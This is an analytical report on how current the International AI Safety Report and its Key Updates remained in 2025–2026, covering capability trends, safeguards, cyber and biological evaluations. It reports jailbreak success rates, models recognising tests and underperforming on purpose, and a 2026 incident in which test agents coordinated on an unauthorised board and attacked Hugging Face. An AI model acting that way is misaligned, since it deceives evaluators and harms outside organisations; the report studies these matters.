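The October Key Update had more evidence about cyber attacks from outside the laboratory than the January report. The January report said that state-sponsored groups were exploring AI. The update said that, according to AI companies, state-linked and criminal groups were using it, for example to study known software flaws and write code. It also cited a contest run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which one AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted in 54 million lines of code, and fixed 61%. The UK's National Cyber Security Centre predicted that AI would almost certainly make attacks more effective by 2027.

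None of this settled whether attackers or defenders gain more. An attacker needs only one serious flaw, while a defender has to find and fix them all. But most attacks take several steps, and each step gives the defender a chance to notice. The January report called the balance unclear, and so did the October Key Update. The Key Update also dropped the January description of hacking tasks as low or medium in complexity, without giving a new rating. It said instead that AI still had significant weaknesses in carrying out a full attack without human guidance. That was probably more useful to readers, because it described what an attacker would still need.

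#### Jobs, companions and models that recognise tests

The January edition warned that AI could automate many tasks, but noted that many economists expected new jobs to offset at least part of the losses. By October, several studies had found no measurable effect on overall employment or wages. The main exception was work by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, which suggested that employment may have fallen among young workers in jobs where AI is widely used. Their result fits both the warning and the economists' expectation, since early losses might spread or stay confined to one group.

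The January report had no section on AI companions, which are chatbots designed for lasting personal relationships with their users. The October update gives them two paragraphs. Some services report tens of millions of users. Some researchers have found that companions can reduce loneliness, while others describe emotional dependence and link some cases of self-harm to companions. The update calls the risks underexplored and does not estimate how common the harms are. A short update could raise a subject like this months before the next full edition, even with limited evidence.

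The passage on models that recognise tests describes some laboratory conditions under which models worked out that they were being evaluated and changed their behaviour, for instance by performing worse than they could. One of the studies behind this finding, by Greenblatt and colleagues, appeared in December 2024, after the cut-off for the January 2025 report, so it entered the series about ten months later.

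The January report described a broad consensus that current AI could not escape human control. The October update neither repeated this nor withdrew it. It cited Phuong and colleagues, who found that models were not yet skilled enough at such behaviour to cause harm, and a critique by Summerfield and colleagues, who compared the research with early claims that apes had learned language. These doubts are reasonable, but if even a few models hold back during tests, some of the update's other results are less reassuring, including those that companies use to decide how dangerous a model is. The update mentioned this problem for oversight in general but did not apply it to the results in its own section on biological risk.

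### The November update and safeguards

#### Layers of protection

The January executive summary had already described combining several safeguards as helpful but costly. In November, Bengio's team built the update around this approach, calling it defence-in-depth. Developers first train a model to refuse harmful requests. When they put it into a product, they add filters that check its inputs and outputs. After release, they or others monitor how people use it and trace the content it produces.

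A simple calculation shows the appeal. Suppose each of three layers misses one harmful request in ten. If the layers fail independently, the chance that all three miss the same request is

0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.001,

or one in a thousand. Independence is the weak point. If the requests that get past the training also tend to get past the filters, the true figure could be close to one in ten. The writers cite McKenzie and colleagues, who showed that attacks designed to defeat each layer in turn can get through several of them.

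The January edition said that attackers could get around safeguards "with low to moderate effort". The November update put a number on it. According to figures from developers, attackers with ten tries succeeded about half the time, and this rate had been falling slightly. Let *q* be the chance that a single try succeeds. If the tries are independent,

1 − (1 − *q*)¹⁰ = 0.5,

which gives a *q* of about 7%. A model can therefore resist 93 attacks in 100 and still fail against half of the people who keep trying. Real attackers also learn from their failures, so a determined one would probably do better than the formula suggests. This is a new figure for an old judgement, and the judgement comes out looking about right.

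The last layer was not much more reliable. Researchers had improved watermarks, the hidden marks that identify AI-generated text and images, but others showed that fairly simple editing could remove or forge them. The International AI Safety Report had already said in January that moderately skilled people could usually get around watermarks.

#### Company safety frameworks

A Frontier AI Safety Framework is a company's published plan for handling dangerous capabilities. The company decides in advance which capabilities would concern it, tests its models for them, and commits to measures such as tighter security or a delayed release if a model reaches a set threshold. The January executive summary mentioned that companies were developing such plans but gave no count. By November at least 12 companies had one, more than twice as many as at the start of the year.

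This number, the most quotable in the update, only measures documents, and many of the commitments are voluntary. Wang and colleagues found that companies had kept their earlier promises to the White House unevenly, with the worst record on protecting their models from theft. Many frameworks also don't connect a capability to the harm it might cause, so outsiders can't easily tell why a company set a threshold where it did. An OECD analysis of 20 organisations in a related reporting scheme found that few disclosed their full methods.

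Governments had also acted, the EU with its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI and South Korea with its Basic Act on AI. Most of these measures dated from 2025, and the November update considered it too early to judge them. It therefore recorded much more activity than the January edition, but very little evidence on whether that activity made anyone safer.

#### Stronger safeguards at three developers

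The three developers who strengthened their safeguards had slightly different reasons. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 under its AI Safety Level 3, which combines stronger security against theft of the model with limits on its use for weapons, because it could not rule out that the model had crossed the relevant threshold. OpenAI treated GPT-5 and ChatGPT Agent as "High capability" because it could not rule out that they would help a novice create a biological weapon. Google DeepMind went a little further and concluded that Gemini 2.5 Deep Think had enough knowledge to count as an early warning sign. The November Key Update described all three developers as unable to rule out misuse, which omits Google DeepMind's stronger conclusion.

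Compared with January's single move from "low" to "medium", this is a new risk judgement and the most important change in either update. These companies added protection because they lacked proof of safety, which shifts the burden of proof. This is one practical way to handle the evidence dilemma, at least where the precaution is a small burden compared with the possible harm.

The evidence, however, comes from the developers' own documents. Hardly anyone else could have supplied it, but readers still have to trust each company's account of its tests and of how well the new protections work. The team marks sources from AI companies with an asterisk, and about a quarter of the references in each update have one.

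#### Open and closed models

The new safeguards work only while the developer controls the model. Anyone can download an open-weight model, change it and run it without the developer's filters. The January executive summary explained this problem but gave no figure for how far open models trailed the best closed ones. The November Key Update put the gap at less than a year and said it had been shrinking. The figure was new, but one of its two sources, an Epoch AI study, dates from 2024.

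The gap between closed and open models limits how much the precautions can achieve. If a closed model needs special protection because of its biological knowledge, and open models catch up within a year, the protection is useful for less than a year unless the open models have safeguards that survive modification. The November Key Update called the available techniques immature. Developers can try to remove dangerous knowledge from a trained model, but other people can restore it with a little further training. Leaving the dangerous material out of the original training data seems to work better.

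The update cites six families of open language models as examples of recent progress. Four come from the Chinese developers Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu, none of which is among the 12 companies the update lists as having a safety framework. The update covers the open models and the frameworks in separate parts and does not connect them. A policymaker who read only the highlights would see that the number of frameworks had doubled, but could easily miss that most of the developers of these open models were not on the list.

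## How old the evidence was when people read it

The first Key Update came out 259 days after the January 2025 edition, and the second full edition followed 111 days later. For 70% of the time between the two full editions, the January text was therefore the series' most recent account of AI capabilities. How much the update helped depends on the evidence cutoff for each publication and how long readers then had to wait for the next one.

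### Cut-offs and publication dates

| Publication | Evidence cut-off | Published | Production lag | Days since previous publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interim Report | Not established | May 2024 | Not established | – |
| First full edition | 5 December 2024 (stated) | 29 January 2025 | 55 days | 243 to 273 |
| First Key Update | 8 September 2025 (estimate) | 15 October 2025 | 37 days | 259 |
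| Second Key Update | 10 October to 1 November 2025 (estimate) | 25 November 2025 | 24 to 46 days | 41 |
| Second full edition | 30 November 2025 (stated) | 3 February 2026 | 65 days | 70 |

For the second edition, the wording "before December 2025" makes 30 November the last possible day. The Interim Report gives only a month, so the calculations below exclude it.

The estimates for the Key Updates come from their newest preprints. Preprint servers number papers in order of arrival, and the newest datable preprint in the October update has a number from about 8 September, which gives a lag of 37 days. The lag was shorter if the search for evidence continued after that date. It was closer to 50 days if that preprint was a late addition, because the others date from August or earlier.

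For the November update, the later date comes from the preprint a reviewer may have suggested. The earlier date comes from the next newest preprint, on the image watermarking system SynthID-Image.

The second full edition had a production lag ten days longer than the first, though it was much shorter. The Key Updates had shorter lags than either. But these differences of a few weeks are small compared with the gaps between publications, which were very uneven. Bengio's team published nothing for 259 days and then published three reports in 111 days.

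Staffing may explain this. Bengio and colleagues describe February to July 2025 as the planning phase for the second edition, and the two lead writers of that edition also led both updates. In the spring, the team was still settling the edition's scope and probably had nobody free to write an update. Once the writers were in place, they could draft the updates and the full report from much of the same reading. The cut-off for the February edition fell five days after the November update came out, so the work on the two must have overlapped.

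### Average age in 2025

Between two publications, the age of evidence climbs steadily from the production lag, *P*, to *P* + *W*, where *W* is the wait in days. The average of a quantity that rises in a straight line is the midpoint between its first and last values, so

average age = *P* + *W*/2.

This assumes that people are equally likely to open the report on any day. If half of them read it on the day it appeared and the rest were spread evenly over the year, the average would be *P* + *W*/4. News coverage probably brings some readers in early, so the first formula overestimates the average for readers as a group. It is still right for an official who needs the assessment when a decision comes up, since decisions do not cluster around publication dates.

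The two full editions appeared 370 days apart. If there had been no Key Update, the average age of the evidence on capabilities over that period would have been

55 + 370/2 = 240 days,

with a peak of 425 days just before the February 2026 edition.

The October update split this period into two stretches. In the first, which lasted 259 days, the age rose from 55 to 314 days and averaged 184.5. In the second, which lasted 111 days, it rose from 37 to 148 and averaged 92.5. Weighting each average by the length of its stretch gives

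(259 × 184.5 + 111 × 92.5) / 370 ≈ 157 days.

A shorter calculation gives the same answer. The October update's evidence was 277 days newer than the January edition's, but readers had it for only 111 of the 370 days, or 30% of the time. The update therefore lowered the average age of the evidence by 30% of 277 days, which is 83 days, from 240 days to 157.

The uncertainty about the cut-off hardly changes the average age, which depended much more on the publication date. Each extra day of production lag applied to only 30% of the period, so the average would be 155 days with a lag of 30 days and 161 days with a lag of 50.

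If the team had published the update one day earlier, with a cut-off one day earlier too, readers on 14 October would have had evidence that was 37 days old instead of 313, a gain of 276 days. Their evidence would have been one day older on each of the next 111 days. The gain is well over twice the total loss, so the update came too late by this measure. Each further day earlier would also have brought a net gain, until the peak age before the update equalled the peak age before the next full edition. For 2025, that point is at about 24 July.

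| Timing of the capabilities update | Average age | Peak age |
|---|---|---|
| None | 240 days | 425 days |
| 15 October 2025 (actual) | 157 days | 314 days |
| 24 July 2025, with the same production lag | 138 days | 231 days |

An update in mid-July would have reduced the average age of the evidence almost exactly as much as one on 24 July. The October update achieved about four fifths of the largest reduction possible with a single update, which is better than its late date suggests. It did less to reduce the maximum age, because someone who consulted the series in early October 2025 was still relying on evidence that was ten months old.

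An average in days doesn't reflect what happened on those days. An update on 24 July would have had a cut-off of about 17 June, so the gold-medal results at the Mathematical Olympiad in July and the release of GPT-5 in August would have had to wait for the February edition. The team may not have chosen October for this reason, but the October update was more interesting than a July one would have been.

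The age of evidence also leaves out the evidence lag, because it is counted only from a report's cut-off. For example, METR's experiment with experienced software developers tested AI tools from early 2025 and came out in July. By the day the October update reported it, those tools were at least six months old. The November update's chart of attacks on AI models ends with models released in July 2025, about four months before publication. In both cases, newer systems were on sale by the time the update came out, even though its cut-off was only weeks earlier.

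### Why the second update does not lower the figure

The November update appeared during the second stretch but brought no newer evidence on capabilities. It covered safeguards and risk management, and its introduction only summarised the October update's findings on capabilities. A reader in December 2025 who wanted to know how well AI could write software still had to use evidence from early September.

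Readers waited 300 days for new evidence on safeguards, so the evidence they had reached a maximum age of 355 days. Its average age over the whole period was between 177 and 182 days, depending on which cut-off is right for the November update. That average is about 60 days lower than 240, compared with a reduction of 83 days for capabilities.

For topics that neither update covered, the average stayed at 240 days. The February 2026 edition also left out some of these topics, such as bias and environmental impact, and by 7 October 2026 the series' last full evidence on them was 671 days old. A single figure for how current the International AI Safety Report is would be misleading, because its evidence on that date was either ten or 22 months old, depending on the topic.

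### What the delay meant in AI progress

How much a 259-day delay matters depends on how much AI changed in that time, and test scores are one way to measure the change. Bengio and his two lead writers reported in Transformer that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a set of PhD-level science questions, rose from about 75% to 85% between December 2024 and October 2025. In one study of software flaws, the share that leading models could exploit at the first attempt rose from below 10% to almost 30% during 2025.

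It is hard to calculate a rate of progress from these numbers. A score of 85% can rise by at most 15 points, however much the models improve. The starting point may also be in dispute. The same article put the best score on FrontierMath at about 10% at the start of 2025 and 25% in October, but OpenAI had already claimed 25% for o3 in December 2024. By OpenAI's figure, the best score had not risen in ten months.

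METR's 50% time horizon is more convenient, because it has no upper limit built into it and has grown roughly exponentially. If it doubles every *D* days, then over *t* days it grows by a factor of

2^(*t*/*D*).

The result depends heavily on *D*, and METR's estimate of *D* depends on which models it includes. In *Time Horizon 1.1*, published in January 2026, METR gave three rates. The slowest is fitted to models released since 2019, and the other two to models released since 2023 and since 2024, respectively.

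| Models in METR's fit | Doubling time | Growth over 157 days | Growth over 240 days | Growth over 259 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Since 2019 | 196 days | 1.7-fold | 2.3-fold | 2.5-fold |
| Since 2023 | 131 days | 2.3-fold | 3.6-fold | 3.9-fold |
| Since 2024 | 89 days | 3.4-fold | 6.5-fold | 7.5-fold |

The long fit covers the longest period, but it includes years when progress was slower. The fit since 2024 describes the recent period best, but it uses the shortest run of data, so one unusually strong model can shift it. METR also corrected its method in March 2026, which cut the horizons of recent models by up to 20% and would lengthen the doubling times somewhat.

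The figures available to Bengio's team in 2025 support the middle row. Bengio reported a rise from 18 minutes to over two hours within a year, an increase of at least 6.7-fold, or a doubling about every 133 days. The article in Transformer gave a rise from about 40 minutes to over two hours between January and August, which is nearly the same rate. Both rates slightly underestimate the speed, since "over two hours" is a minimum, and METR made those measurements before it revised its set of tasks.

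At the middle rate, the best models could handle tasks nearly four times as long on the day of the first Key Update as on the day of the January edition. The other two columns show the average age of the evidence with and without the update. Without it, the evidence would have been 240 days old on average, from a time when the best horizon was less than a third of the current one. The update reduced the average age to 157 days, but the best horizon at that age was still a little under half the current one.

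At this speed, even the production lag noticeably dates the evidence. *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (Office of the Chair of the International AI Safety Report, 2026) described the new edition as "up-to-date" on the day it came out. Its newest evidence was then 65 days old, long enough for the horizon to grow by about 40%. Few people would object to that description for a report of that size, but it did not stay accurate for long.

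This conversion supports only limited conclusions. The time horizon comes from software and reasoning tasks, and a fourfold rise doesn't make AI four times as useful in an office or four times as dangerous. The time horizon also depends on the success rate. In the February 2026 edition, Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI agents could "reliably" complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour, up from under ten minutes a year earlier. That is at least a threefold rise in a year, or about 2.2-fold over 259 days. The actual rise could easily have been larger, but this minimum is well below the 3.9-fold rise in the table.

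Evidence on some subjects also goes out of date much more slowly than evidence on capabilities. The October update did not change the January judgement on jobs, so officials who had relied on that judgement until then lost very little because of the delay. The delay mattered more for officials concerned with biological risk, because the January text predated the stronger safeguards at three leading developers.

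### Updates since February 2026

Web and news searches up to 7 October 2026 found no Key Update after the February 2026 edition. On a page revised on 1 June 2026, Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources describes the November update as the second of two updates to the January 2025 edition. This is consistent with there being no third update by then, but the description would not necessarily cover a new series.

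Without an update, the newest evidence in the series was 311 days old on 7 October 2026, three days short of its October 2025 peak. Its age averaged 188 days over the 246 days since the February edition, ten days more than in the 246 days after the January 2025 edition. The longer production lag accounts for the whole difference.

It is too early to conclude from the lack of a Key Update in 2026 that the team has decided to stop. The first Key Update came 259 days after a full edition, and the same interval in 2026 ends on 20 October. In his foreword to that update, published in October 2025, Bengio explained why the team was releasing such reports but did not commit it to a number or a timetable. His reason, that important changes can happen within months or even weeks, applies to 2026 at least as well as to 2025. If no update comes, the newest evidence will be a year old on 30 November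 2026.

Readers got one newer assessment on 1 July, when the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, which Bengio co-chairs with the journalist Maria Ressa, released its first findings (Xinhua, *UN scientific panel releases preliminary report on AI governance*, 2026). The panel is a separate body, so its report isn't a Key Update. The report covers seven areas, including human rights and environmental effects, and an official looking for something more recent than the January 2025 edition on those two subjects could start there. Bengio and colleagues had narrowed the February edition partly to complement the panel's work.

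The timing of the third full edition matters more to the average than anything that could still happen in 2026, because the wait may be much longer than last time. If the team keeps to its habit of publishing for a summit, the next one opens in Geneva on 21 June 2027, which is 503 days after the February 2026 edition. With no update in between, the average age of the evidence over that period would be

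65 + 503/2 ≈ 317 days,

and the peak would be 568 days. At METR's middle rate, the time horizon would grow about 20-fold in 568 days, though nobody should put much trust in a trend extended that far.

One update on capabilities would lower the average age of the evidence to about 177 days if it came out on 20 October 2026 with the same 37-day lag as in 2025. That is three weeks after the ideal date under the equal-peaks rule, around 28 September, but the difference adds only about one day to the average. Delaying the update until 20 January 2027 would leave the average at about 202 days, and readers would spend the autumn and early winter with evidence up to 416 days old.

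## How the February 2026 edition's claims held up during 2026

An average age in days does not show officials which findings are out of date. By early October 2026, no Key Update had followed the February 2026 edition, although new models and studies had come out in the ten months since its evidence cut-off.

Later evidence can replace a figure with a newer measurement or show that a trend has changed speed or reversed. Sometimes a conclusion no longer follows from the evidence, and readers have to abandon it.

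| Claim in February 2026 | State of the claim by October 2026 |
|---|---|
| AI agents reliably complete some half-hour programming tasks | Figure overtaken by April; growth faster than the edition's trend |
| AI cannot carry out cyberattacks on its own | Judgement overtaken for weakly defended networks |
| Developers could not rule out that AI helps novices make biological weapons | Judgement stands; evidence on novices more mixed |
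| Current AI lacks the capabilities for loss of control | Judgement stands on the edition's definition; some supporting evidence overtaken |
| Models increasingly tell tests from real use | Direction stands; no figure to overtake |

These five claims can't give a failure rate for the 155-page report, because anyone choosing claims in October 2026 will tend to pick ones that later events bear on. The report is also a synthesis of existing research, not a forecast. A statement that AI "cannot yet" do something described the evidence available in November 2025, and it may have been right then even if a model did it in April 2026.

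### Findings carried over from the Key Updates

Some of the edition's findings were already a few months old when it came out. Bengio and colleagues wrote that the best systems succeed half the time on software tasks lasting just over two hours, the same figure they had given in October 2025. This figure probably describes GPT-5, which has a 50% time horizon of around 2 hours and 17 minutes in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, a page that METR updates as it tests new models. METR added GPT-5 on 6 August 2025, six months before the edition appeared.

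The result from the DARPA hacking contest also came from the October update, but its wording changed slightly. According to the chapter on cyberattacks, the AI system found 77% of the flaws that the organisers had planted, but according to the executive summary, it found 77% of the vulnerabilities "present in real software". The second claim is much stronger, because nobody knows how many flaws real software contains.

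The edition also restored a separate description of Google DeepMind's early warning about biological risk, in a box. The November update had included the warning only in a general statement about three developers, and the edition's executive summary returned to that general wording.

The most important change concerned models that recognise when they are being tested. The October update had treated this as a laboratory finding with doubtful consequences. In February, Bengio and colleagues included it in their opening list of key developments and warned that dangerous capabilities could go undetected before release. The Key Updates had in effect been early drafts of parts of the edition. This improved its quality, but readers of both updates found few new capability figures in it.

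### Half-hour programming tasks

The edition's headline claim about AI agents was that they could "reliably complete some tasks" that take a programmer about half an hour. Later chapters make clear that "reliably" means 80% of the time. One gives the 80% time horizon as 25 minutes and another as 30.

Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February, two days after the edition came out, according to a comment on the LessWrong forum post *Claude Mythos Preview System Card*. METR added its measurement of the model on 20 February. METR says testing a model typically takes at least one to two weeks, because staff have to set up access, run about 1,000 attempts, restart those that break and review suspicious successes. Even a single number that METR produces routinely therefore has an evidence lag of some weeks.

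By 20 April, the best 80% time horizon was 1.5 hours, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). On 8 May, METR added an early version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, with an 80% time horizon of 3 hours and 6 minutes. The half-hour figure was too low by a factor of three in April and about six in May.

Some increase was predictable. Bengio and colleagues reported that the 80% horizon had been doubling about every seven months and said that, if this continued, AI could complete tasks of several hours by 2027. By spring, the AI Futures Project's two forecasters had cut their estimates of the current doubling time from 5.5 months to 4 and 4.5 months, partly because METR's revised measurements showed faster growth (*Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, 2026). The table below starts from a 30-minute horizon on 30 November 2025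 and applies each rate.

| Doubling time | 20 April 2026 | 8 May 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 months (February 2026 edition) | 47 minutes | 50 minutes |
| 4.5 months | 61 minutes | 67 minutes |
| 4 months | 67 minutes | 74 minutes |
| Best horizon measured | 90 minutes | 186 minutes |

At the edition's rate, the horizon would have reached 186 minutes in June 2027, about 13 months later than it did. The choice of starting point doesn't explain the gap, because a four-month doubling time from GPT-5's 25 minutes in August 2025 still gives only about two hours by 8 May.

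A single model can lie well above a trend without changing it, though, and METR altered its set of tasks in January and corrected a statistical mistake in March, so the figures are not perfectly comparable. There is also a problem at the top of the scale. METR fits a curve to each model's successes and failures and reads both horizons off it, and it warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. For the models in the edition, the 50% horizon was roughly five times the 80% horizon. If the same ratio held for Mythos Preview, its 50% horizon would be

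5 × 3.1 hours ≈ 16 hours,

which is just where METR's tasks stop being a good measure. The 80% figure is therefore the safer of the two, but it comes from the same curve and is not immune to the problem.

Estimating the horizon from other tests works badly. The LessWrong commenter used SWE-bench Verified scores to estimate an 80% horizon of 11 hours for Mythos Preview, more than three times what METR measured a month later. The commenter admitted that the method fails when scores approach the test's ceiling.

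Forecasters outside Bengio's team were also slow to see this coming. The Forecasting Research Institute asked AI experts, skilled generalist forecasters and members of the public to predict the best 80% horizon at the end of 2026. Their median answers were 3.4, 3.5 and 3 hours, respectively. METR's result for Mythos Preview, published while the survey was still open, had already reached the public's prediction for December and nearly reached the experts'.

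The edition's sentence about half-hour tasks is still literally true because it includes the word "some". But most people would read it as a description of the best available AI, and an official who did so was badly out of date by May. The cautions around the figure held up better. Bengio and colleagues wrote that an 80% success rate probably falls short of what many professions would need before letting AI work alone. They also listed independent multi-day projects among the things AI could not do, and a three-hour horizon does not contradict that. METR adds that its tasks are tidier than real work and that its horizons are closer to what a new hire could do than to what an employee who knows the project could do.

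### Cyberattacks without human help

Bengio and colleagues wrote that AI systems were automating more parts of cyberattacks but "cannot yet execute them autonomously". They cited a developer's November 2025 report that an attacker had used its models for 80% to 90% of the work in an intrusion, with people stepping in only at critical decisions. But according to the research they reviewed, AI could not reliably complete a long attack. It ran irrelevant commands, lost track of what it had already done and failed to recover from simple errors.

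The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which hosts the report's secretariat, tested this in April 2026. It had built a simulated company network that takes 32 steps to take over, from first reconnaissance to full control, and estimates that a person would need 20 hours to complete them. *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reports that Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, in 3 of 10 attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for Claude Opus 4.6, the next best model. It also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level hacking exercises, none of which any model could solve before April 2025.

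OpenAI's GPT-5.5 became the second model to complete the simulation, according to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*. In May, AISI tested a newer version of Mythos Preview. The results were 6 out of 10 on the same network and 3 out of 10 on a second network called Cooling Tower, as quoted in Shah (2026), *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*.

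The rise from three successes to six in a month could easily be luck, because each version had only ten attempts. If the two versions were equally good, a gap at least that large would appear more than a third of the time. The result on Cooling Tower, a network that includes industrial control equipment, is better evidence of improvement because the April version had never got past the network's ordinary office systems.

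These results make the edition's judgement out of date for small, weakly defended company systems. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack such systems on its own once given network access. An attacker who can easily try again doesn't need a model that succeeds reliably, and this one completed an attack three times in ten. The simulations had no defenders watching, lacked security tools that many real networks have, and did not penalise the model for actions that would set off an alarm. AISI therefore could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended organisation.

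In November 2025, just before the edition's cut-off, AISI estimated that the length of cyber tasks that models could complete was doubling every eight months. By February 2026, its internal estimate of the doubling time had fallen to 4.7 months. AISI published the newer estimate in May in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (2026), which added that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even that rate. AISI did not know whether the two models marked a new trend. AISI, which houses the report's secretariat, therefore had the newer estimate in the month the edition came out, but the report's writers could hardly have used it before AISI published it.

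None of these tests provides much evidence about whether AI helps attackers more than defenders. Bengio and colleagues called this uncertain, and a simulation without defenders can't settle it.

### Biological weapons and the trial of novices

The edition's main claim about biological weapons was that several developers had added safeguards in 2025 because they "could not exclude the possibility" that new models would help novices develop such weapons. Bengio and colleagues also wrote that controlled studies and new tests suggested AI could help substantially more than the internet alone, but they called for larger studies to confirm this. They mentioned one that the Frontier Model Forum, an industry consortium, had helped fund, but its results were not yet out.

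A study that fits this description, *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026), appeared on 18 February, 15 days after the edition. It was a randomised trial with 153 people who had very little laboratory experience. The Frontier Model Forum was one of the funders. Luca Righetti, a senior author of the trial, was also an informal reviewer of the edition, so at least one reviewer presumably knew that results were coming.

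For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, the participants worked on tasks that together served as a proxy for making a virus from its genetic sequence. Half of them could use the internet, and the other half could also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI with the safety filters switched off. They received no training in laboratory technique. The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks.

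Only 4 of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference is not statistically significant, but that doesn't show that AI made no difference. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it, and so few people succeeded that the two groups could not be meaningfully compared. The 95% confidence interval for the ratio of the two success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with AI cutting a novice's chances by three quarters or more than doubling them.

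The secondary results suggest a modest benefit from AI. In growing cells, the easiest of the core tasks, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, and the AI group succeeded about six days sooner. The researchers also divided the work into 22 steps, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. After seeing the results, the researchers added a statistical model that pooled the tasks. It estimated a 1.4-fold improvement on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. But the AI models often gave wrong answers on the task that required designing DNA, and both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

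This result weakens the edition's remark about substantial help, at least for hands-on work with the models of mid-2025. It doesn't refute the earlier study behind the remark, which used proxy tasks for acquiring a weapon, because planning and laboratory skill are different. The developers had said that they could not rule out serious help to novices, and the trial can't rule it out either, because its interval is so wide.

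Publication speed made little difference here. The trial ended on 22 August 2025, and its results appeared 180 days later. By then Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6, but the participants had done most of their work with models such as o3 and Claude Opus 4. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their results as a worst-case estimate for newer AI. Even if Bengio's team could have published overnight, it would have had no trial of novices using the models then on sale.

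In June 2026, Anthropic wrote in its system card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers. But it judged that the model had not reached the company's threshold for novel chemical or biological weapons. Bengio and colleagues had described a debate over whether AI mainly makes existing experts more efficient or enables beginners. Anthropic's assessment gives some support to the view that it mainly helps experts, though the evidence comes from the company that sells the model.

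### Loss of control and the incidents of summer 2026

The edition defines loss of control strictly. The executive summary describes it as AI systems operating outside anyone's control "with no clear path to regaining control", while the chapter on the subject requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. Bengio and colleagues wrote that current systems "lack the capabilities to pose such risks".

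A real case in July 2026 challenged this. OpenAI's *OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* (2026) says the company found on 20 July that a large group of its own AI agents had probably attacked Hugging Face, which hosts AI models. The attack ran from 11 to 13 July, during a test of the agents' hacking skills, and Hugging Face disclosed it on 16 July. METR, which investigated independently, reported in August that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised board. About 700 of them joined the attack. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that its models had broken into three organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported.

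For about a week after the attack, OpenAI did not know that its agents were responsible, so it is fair to say that they had acted outside its control. But once OpenAI had identified them, it moved to contain them. It therefore had a way to regain control, and nothing suggests that doing so was close to impossible. The attack was not loss of control under either wording of Bengio and colleagues' definition. An incident would overturn their judgement only if agents kept running despite a serious effort to shut them down, for instance by copying themselves to computers that their developer could not reach.

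Some of the evidence behind the judgement has held up less well. Bengio and colleagues wrote that researchers had seen the relevant behaviour only in rudimentary forms in laboratories, and that models that showed it typically failed in basic ways or were caught. In July, agents attacked a real company, which reported the attack before the developer had traced them. After that attack, it is also hard to repeat the edition's statement that nobody had reported a fully autonomous cyberattack in the real world.

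The chapter on loss of control was more useful on the conditions for an incident: a system must have the necessary capabilities, tend to use them harmfully, and run in a setting that gives it the opportunity. Opportunity involves the system's access to other systems and its permission to act on them. In Anthropic's case, the company said, wrongly configured tests gave the models that opportunity. An official who had taken only the reassuring sentence about capabilities from the edition would have missed this condition.

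The strict definition separates an embarrassing but recoverable failure from a catastrophe, which is sensible because people who use one term for both will misjudge both. But it also means that the headline judgement can stay true through a series of worsening incidents and change only when recovery is no longer possible. Officials need to hear about those incidents well before then, and the edition puts most of its material on lesser failures in a separate chapter on reliability.

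### Models that recognise tests

Bengio and colleagues wrote that it had "become more common" for models to distinguish tests from real use. Their examples include OpenAI's o3, which wrote in its reasoning that a task might be a trap to see whether it would perform badly on purpose. In other experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous skills when researchers told them a high score would lead to restrictions.

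The claim gives a direction but no rate, so a newer figure can't make it outdated. The July attack is consistent with it. METR concluded that the agents seemed to be trying mainly to understand how the test's scoring program worked, rather than to get the answers. This is related to the behaviour described in the edition, since a system that pays attention to how people will score it must in some sense treat its task as a test. But this is a single incident, and it does not show how often models recognise ordinary safety tests or perform differently when they do.

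The claim also affects how far to trust the other results from 2026. When a model exploits a loophole in the scoring, it looks more capable than it is, but evaluators can correct for this if they find the loophole in the records of a run. Deliberate underperformance makes a model look less capable and is harder to correct for, because it leaves no false success to inspect. Statements about what AI cannot do, including the one on loss of control, are therefore less reliable than statements about what it can do.

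### What a mid-2026 update could have corrected

If Bengio's team had published a Key Update on 30 June 2026 with the same estimated 37-day production lag as in October 2025, its evidence cutoff would have been 24 May. The team could have replaced the half-hour figure with METR's three hours and reported that models had completed AISI's simulated attacks. It could also have added the trial of novices, which would have softened the remark about substantial help. Each change draws on a short public document, and the first two would have taken perhaps a page.

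The exact date of an update would have mattered. With the same lag, an update published on 1 June would have stopped taking new evidence on 25 April. It would have included Mythos Preview's first attack results but missed METR's measurement and AISI's May tests. It would also have given the best 80% time horizon as 1.5 hours when the record was already twice that.

Publishing on a different timetable could not have supplied evidence on whether 2026 models help novices in a laboratory, or on how AI changes the balance between attackers and defenders outside a simulation. A June update, published two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face, would probably have left the judgement on loss of control unchanged. METR's investigation of that attack came out on 26 August, so an update produced as quickly as the October 2025 one could not have covered the investigation before 2 October.

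## How other scientific assessments deal with the same delay

Other bodies that track a changing subject must also choose between late publication and lighter review. Climate scientists publish assessments every several years, while some medical reviewers search for new studies every month. A UN panel co-chaired by Bengio published its first report less than five months after its members were appointed.

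### Climate reports and a slower subject

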